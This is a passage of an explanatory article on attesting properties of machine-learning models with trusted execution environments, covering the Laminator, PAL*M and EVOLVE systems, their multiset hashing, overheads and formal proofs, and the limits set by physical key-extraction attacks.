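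A suitable test set can also give a misleading score if the company trained the model on it. The training quote would not reveal this, because hashes do not show whether two datasets share records. A measurer could check for shared records inside the enclave, but the paper does not describe one that does. Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by having the company commit to its model before the auditor chooses the test data. Laminator could use the same order, since the model's hash already fixes its weights. The certifier would then have to supply fresh test data for each model, whereas a standard test set needs to be certified only once.

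Laminator also builds a card from whatever fragments the company submits, so a company could measure fairness in ten ways and submit only the most flattering result, which would still have a valid signature. To prevent this, a regulator or customer would have to specify in advance which properties the card must cover and how the company must measure them.

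## 2026: from small classifiers to large language models

The largest model the group ran in Laminator had 14.7 million parameters, but even small language models now have several billion. In January 2026, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues presented a system for models of that size in *PAL*M*. Prach Chantasantitam was then a master's student at Waterloo, and Duddu, Gunn and Asokan were among the co-authors.

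Laminator keeps a whole computation and all its data inside one enclave, but text datasets are often too big for that. The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, takes up more than 800 gigabytes. Standard software leaves a large dataset on disk and fetches each record as it is needed for training, usually in random order. The disk is outside the enclave, so the company controls it. If the enclave hashed the dataset at the start, the company could change records before they were fetched for training. Hashing each record on arrival would catch this, but an ordinary hash of a sequence depends on the order, so every random order would give a different result.

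Language models also need GPUs, which an SGX enclave does not protect. Laminator had no attestations for several common operations: fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a smaller dataset), quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save memory), and chat sessions, where each reply depends on the earlier messages.

### A protected virtual machine and GPU

PAL*M replaces the enclave with a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that holds a complete operating system instead of a single program. The prototype uses Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and an Nvidia H100, a GPU with its own TEE. The GPU and the virtual machine set up shared encryption keys at launch. The GPU also signs a statement about its firmware and settings, which becomes part of the evidence, so a verifier would notice if the company had used an ordinary GPU.

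Suppose a customer wants proof that a company fine-tuned a model on a particular dataset.

1. The customer sends a request that names the operation, the inputs and a "challenge", a value that shows the proof is fresh.
2. The virtual machine loads the inputs, hashes them, fine-tunes the model and hashes the result.
3. The processor combines these hashes with a fingerprint of the virtual machine's software, and a separate Intel enclave signs the whole as a quote.
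4. The customer passes the quote to any number of verifiers, who compare the fingerprints with reference values from Intel and Nvidia and then check the hashes.

A timestamp is a sufficient challenge for most operations. But for a single answer, a company could run the model several times and submit the most flattering attempt. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that verifiers publish one-time numbers that soon expire, which limits the time for such selection but doesn't rule it out.

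The attestation for fine-tuning or quantization links the original model, the settings, the type of change and any new data to the finished model. The attestation for a chat session includes a hash of the whole conversation. Companies usually clean text and split it into tokens before training, which changes its hash, so a preprocessing attestation shows that the processed text came from the raw text.

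### A hash that ignores order

For datasets on disk, the system uses a multiset hash, a fingerprint of a collection that doesn't depend on the order of its members:

MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b), multiplied over every possible record b

M is the collection of records that the program read, M_b is the number of times record b occurs in M, and h(b) is a number computed from b. The multiplication is modulo a large prime, so the program keeps only the remainder after dividing by that prime. The prototype's prime has 2,048 bits, or more than 600 decimal digits.

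Suppose the prime is 101 and three records have the values 7, 12 and 20. The program keeps a running product, which is 84 after two records and 1,680 after the third, leaving a remainder of 64 when divided by 101. If the records arrive in the order 20, 7, 12, the product goes from 20 to 140, which leaves 39, and then to 468, which again leaves 64. If the company swaps the record worth 12 for one worth 13, the result is 2. If the program reads the record worth 7 twice, the result is 44. With a prime this small, a cheat could easily find other records that also give 64, but with the real prime this should be infeasible.

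Because the hash ignores the order of the records, the company could influence the order of training without changing the hash, and this order can affect how fair a model is. The program inside the virtual machine chooses the random order, but the company's disk could return record 3 when the program asks for record 1, and record 1 when it asks for record 3. The hash would stay the same because the collection is the same. To prevent this, the program joins each record to the number it asked for and hashes the two together. Record 3 joined to the number 1 has a different value from record 3 joined to its own number, so a swap changes the final hash.

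The method works only if the program reads every record exactly once. For operations that read part of a dataset, the paper suggests a Merkle tree, a structure of nested hashes that can verify one record at a time. A certifier will probably have identified a dataset by its ordinary hash, so the system can attest that this hash and a multiset hash belong to the same dataset. Doing so took 337.5 seconds for a hundredth of BookCorpus, a collection of text from unpublished novels, so the full collection would take about nine hours.

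### What attestation cost

The group tested training on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. It tested the other model operations on three newer models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The first four rows of the table are for datasets left on disk. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Operation | Without attestation | With attestation | Attestation's share of total time |
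|---|---|---|---|
| Computing a distribution over BookCorpus | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 42.5% |
| Training GPT-2 on BookCorpus | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B | 361.8 min | 369.6 min | 2.1% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 11.2% |
| Chat session of 50 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 11.4% |
| Single answer, Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 66.4% |

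For fine-tuning, the highest share of total time that Chantasantitam and colleagues report for attestation is 2.3%, for Phi-4-Mini, although their timings for that model give 1.4%. Shares of total time make large overheads look smaller. The distribution took 74% longer with attestation, and the single answer took three times as long. The baseline was the same TDX machine running without attestation, so the figures exclude any slowdown from TDX itself.

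Hashing took about 2.5 milliseconds per record for every task. This adds little to fine-tuning, which took roughly 200 to 380 milliseconds per record, but it is a large overhead for computing the distribution, which took only about 2 milliseconds. A variant of the multiset hash that uses elliptic curves cut this overhead by 47%, but its running time depends on the data and could leak information about them, so it suits only public datasets.

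Most of the delay for a single answer comes from hashing the 15-gigabyte model. This happens only once per chat session, so the 29 extra seconds averaged about 0.6 seconds per reply.

When the dataset was in protected memory, attestation took about 0.02% of the total time for the distribution and 0.01% for training. BookCorpus needed at most 5.5 gigabytes of that memory, and the virtual machine had 128, so the group could have avoided the slower method, the multiset hash, for every dataset it tested. The multiset hash is meant for collections such as the Pile, which the experiments did not include.

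The prototype uses one GPU, and the model has to fit in that GPU's memory, while companies train the largest models on thousands of GPUs at once. The paper suggests that each machine could attest its own part of the dataset and that a verifier could multiply the hashes, but it leaves open what happens if some machines are faulty or dishonest.

### What the formal check covers

The group also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a tool that searches for message sequences that would break a stated security rule. In the group's model, the attacker controls the network, the disk and the software that manages the virtual machine. Tamarin proved that a verifier accepts a quote only if Intel's signing enclave produced it, the company launched the virtual machine software named in it, and the stated output came from the stated operation and input. The proofs cover datasets in memory and on disk, with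 both public and secret outputs.

Tamarin checks a description of the protocol, not the Python code that does the hashing, so that code could still contain bugs. The description treats the virtual machine and the GPU as a single trusted unit, so it does not cover the case where a company swaps the GPU. The Tamarin analysis also assumes that equal multiset hashes imply equal data, which the group proved by hand on the condition that nobody can find two different collections with the same hash. Finally, the description excludes attacks that extract signing keys from the hardware.

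### When the prover owns the machine

PAL*M is meant to work even if the company controls everything on its server outside the TEE, but it excludes physical attacks on the hardware and side channels, which are leaks through signals such as timing or power use. Duddu also lists "Attestation keys are not leaked" among the assumptions of the hardware method. These exclusions are common in research on TEEs, where the usual concern is a cloud provider spying on its customers. In property attestation, however, the company running the server may be the one whose claim is being checked.

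The Hacker News (2025) reported in October 2025 that researchers with physical access to servers had recovered secret keys from Intel TDX and AMD's equivalent. According to the report, these included, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines, and the researchers could also use the recovered keys to undermine Nvidia's GPU protection. Chantasantitam's paper cites this work as an example of the kind of attack it excludes.

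According to SecurityWeek, Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to resist attacks requiring physical access. SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue a fix. In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual argues that the weakness will last as long as the hardware because updates cannot remove it. The post describes a similar finding for SGX, so Laminator has the same problem.

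A valid quote now shows a verifier that someone used a genuine key, but not necessarily that the named program ran. A company with a recovered key could sign a statement that half of its records describe women without having counted them. The quote is still good evidence if the verifier has reason to believe the company could not tamper with the server, for instance because it is in a cloud provider's guarded data centre. The verifier then has to trust the cloud provider as well as Intel and Nvidia.

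An ordinary quote does not show where the server is. The Ritual engineer writes that Google Cloud provides no signature tying a TDX machine to its data centres, whereas Microsoft's Azure does. Intel has published a method, Platform Ownership Endorsement, for operators to sign for particular processors, but its tools were not yet available when the engineer wrote. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) propose combining the quote with evidence from a separate security chip to show that both came from the same machine in a known data centre. Such schemes would help a verifier check a company that rents its servers, but they would do little for one checking Google's models in Google's own data centres, because Google would be vouching for itself.

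### Related systems and adoption

Atlas, a 2025 system by Marcin Spoczynski, Marcela Melara and Sebastian Szyller, also uses TEEs. It records which steps a dataset or model went through and adds the records to a public log. Chantasantitam and colleagues say that Atlas shows that a company followed the expected steps, while their own system shows that an output has a stated property. Atlas also leaves GPU work outside the trusted area and hashes whole files, so a company could change records in a file between hashing and use. The public log is an advantage because anyone can look up what a company has attested.

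*Attestable Audits* (2025), by Christoph Schnabl and colleagues, describes a way to run safety tests inside a TEE. An outside auditor loads the test code and data, the company loads its model, and the TEE runs the test and publishes a signed result. Users can then check whether the model they are using is one that passed. The auditor can keep the questions secret from the company, which makes it harder to train a model on them beforehand. The prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Amazon signs the attestations for these, so a verifier has to trust Amazon instead of Intel.

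In *CACTEE*, Akkus and Rimac (2026) describe certificates for datasets, models and software. These certificates can also cover temporary facts about a computation, such as its location or energy use.

Such systems can run on machines with protected GPUs, which Google Cloud and Azure already rent out, and AI companies have been exploring confidential virtual machines. But in its papers and slides, the group describes its own attestation systems as prototypes and names no company or regulator that uses them. In a 2026 talk, Asokan invited discussion of the question "Is PAL*M addressing a real need?" and asked whether it might help check compliance with companies' internal policies.

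Duddu lists a "Technology transfer to Intel (2025)" in the slides *Trustworthy Deployment of Machine Learning Systems*, without saying what Intel received. The entry appears beside an award for a 2024 paper on how defences for machine learning interact, not beside Laminator's award. Aalto SSG's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026), a post on the research group's blog, says this earlier work led to Amulet, a software library that Intel funded. *Amulet* (Waheed, Duddu and colleagues, 2025) has a co-author who did the work while at Intel Labs. The transfer therefore probably concerned Amulet, although none of these sources says so. It is not evidence that Intel adopted property attestation.

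### Duddu's thesis and the move to runtime attestation

In the doctoral thesis *Deployment Concerns in Machine Learning Systems* (Waterloo, June 2026), Duddu judges cryptographic attestation inefficient and attestation based on machine learning "ineffective and easily evaded", and presents trusted hardware as the efficient and effective alternative. The group's experiments support the claim about speed, at least for training. Whether hardware is also more effective depends on who has access to the server, which does not matter for cryptographic proofs.

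The thesis also proposes attesting that a company applied a defence against a particular risk, such as adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand inputs altered to mislead it. Such proof could give a one-sided picture, because adversarial training may also make it easier to find out whether someone's record was in the training data, and may increase discrimination. The thesis therefore proposes that companies also show they have accounted for these side effects. Aalto SSG reports that its method for predicting whether defences conflict was right for 27 of 30 previously untested combinations. A regulator would probably still want an attested test of each risk, since a prediction can be wrong about a particular model.

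As a next step, Duddu proposes runtime attestation to monitor how AI agents use tools such as web browsers to carry out tasks. The existing quotes contain a fingerprint of the software that was present when the TEE started. In the August 2026 master's thesis *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems*, Chantasantitam points out that an attacker could later load a malicious model or corrupt the weights in memory without changing that fingerprint. Agents also read outside material, which may contain hidden instructions, and Asokan suggests using attestations to trace where such material came from.

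In November 2026, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues addressed the runtime problem, without Duddu, in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*. Their system, EVOLVE, is designed to catch problems such as a company charging for a large model but sending some requests to a cheaper one. Before deployment, a modified compiler rewrites the program so that a monitor checks nearly every write to memory and every jump to a function whose address is not fixed in advance. If anything other than the requested model tries to write the answer, the monitor blocks the write and records a violation. The hardware then signs the input, the output and the monitor's record together.

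The group tested EVOLVE on decision trees and small neural networks of up to 29 megabytes. Requests took 7% longer on average for the trees and a little over twice as long for the networks, though the largest delay was under 2 milliseconds. EVOLVE does not yet support GPUs because Nvidia's drivers need a full operating system, which the prototype lacks, and the monitor cannot track what a GPU writes to its own memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave large language models to future work and again exclude physical attacks.
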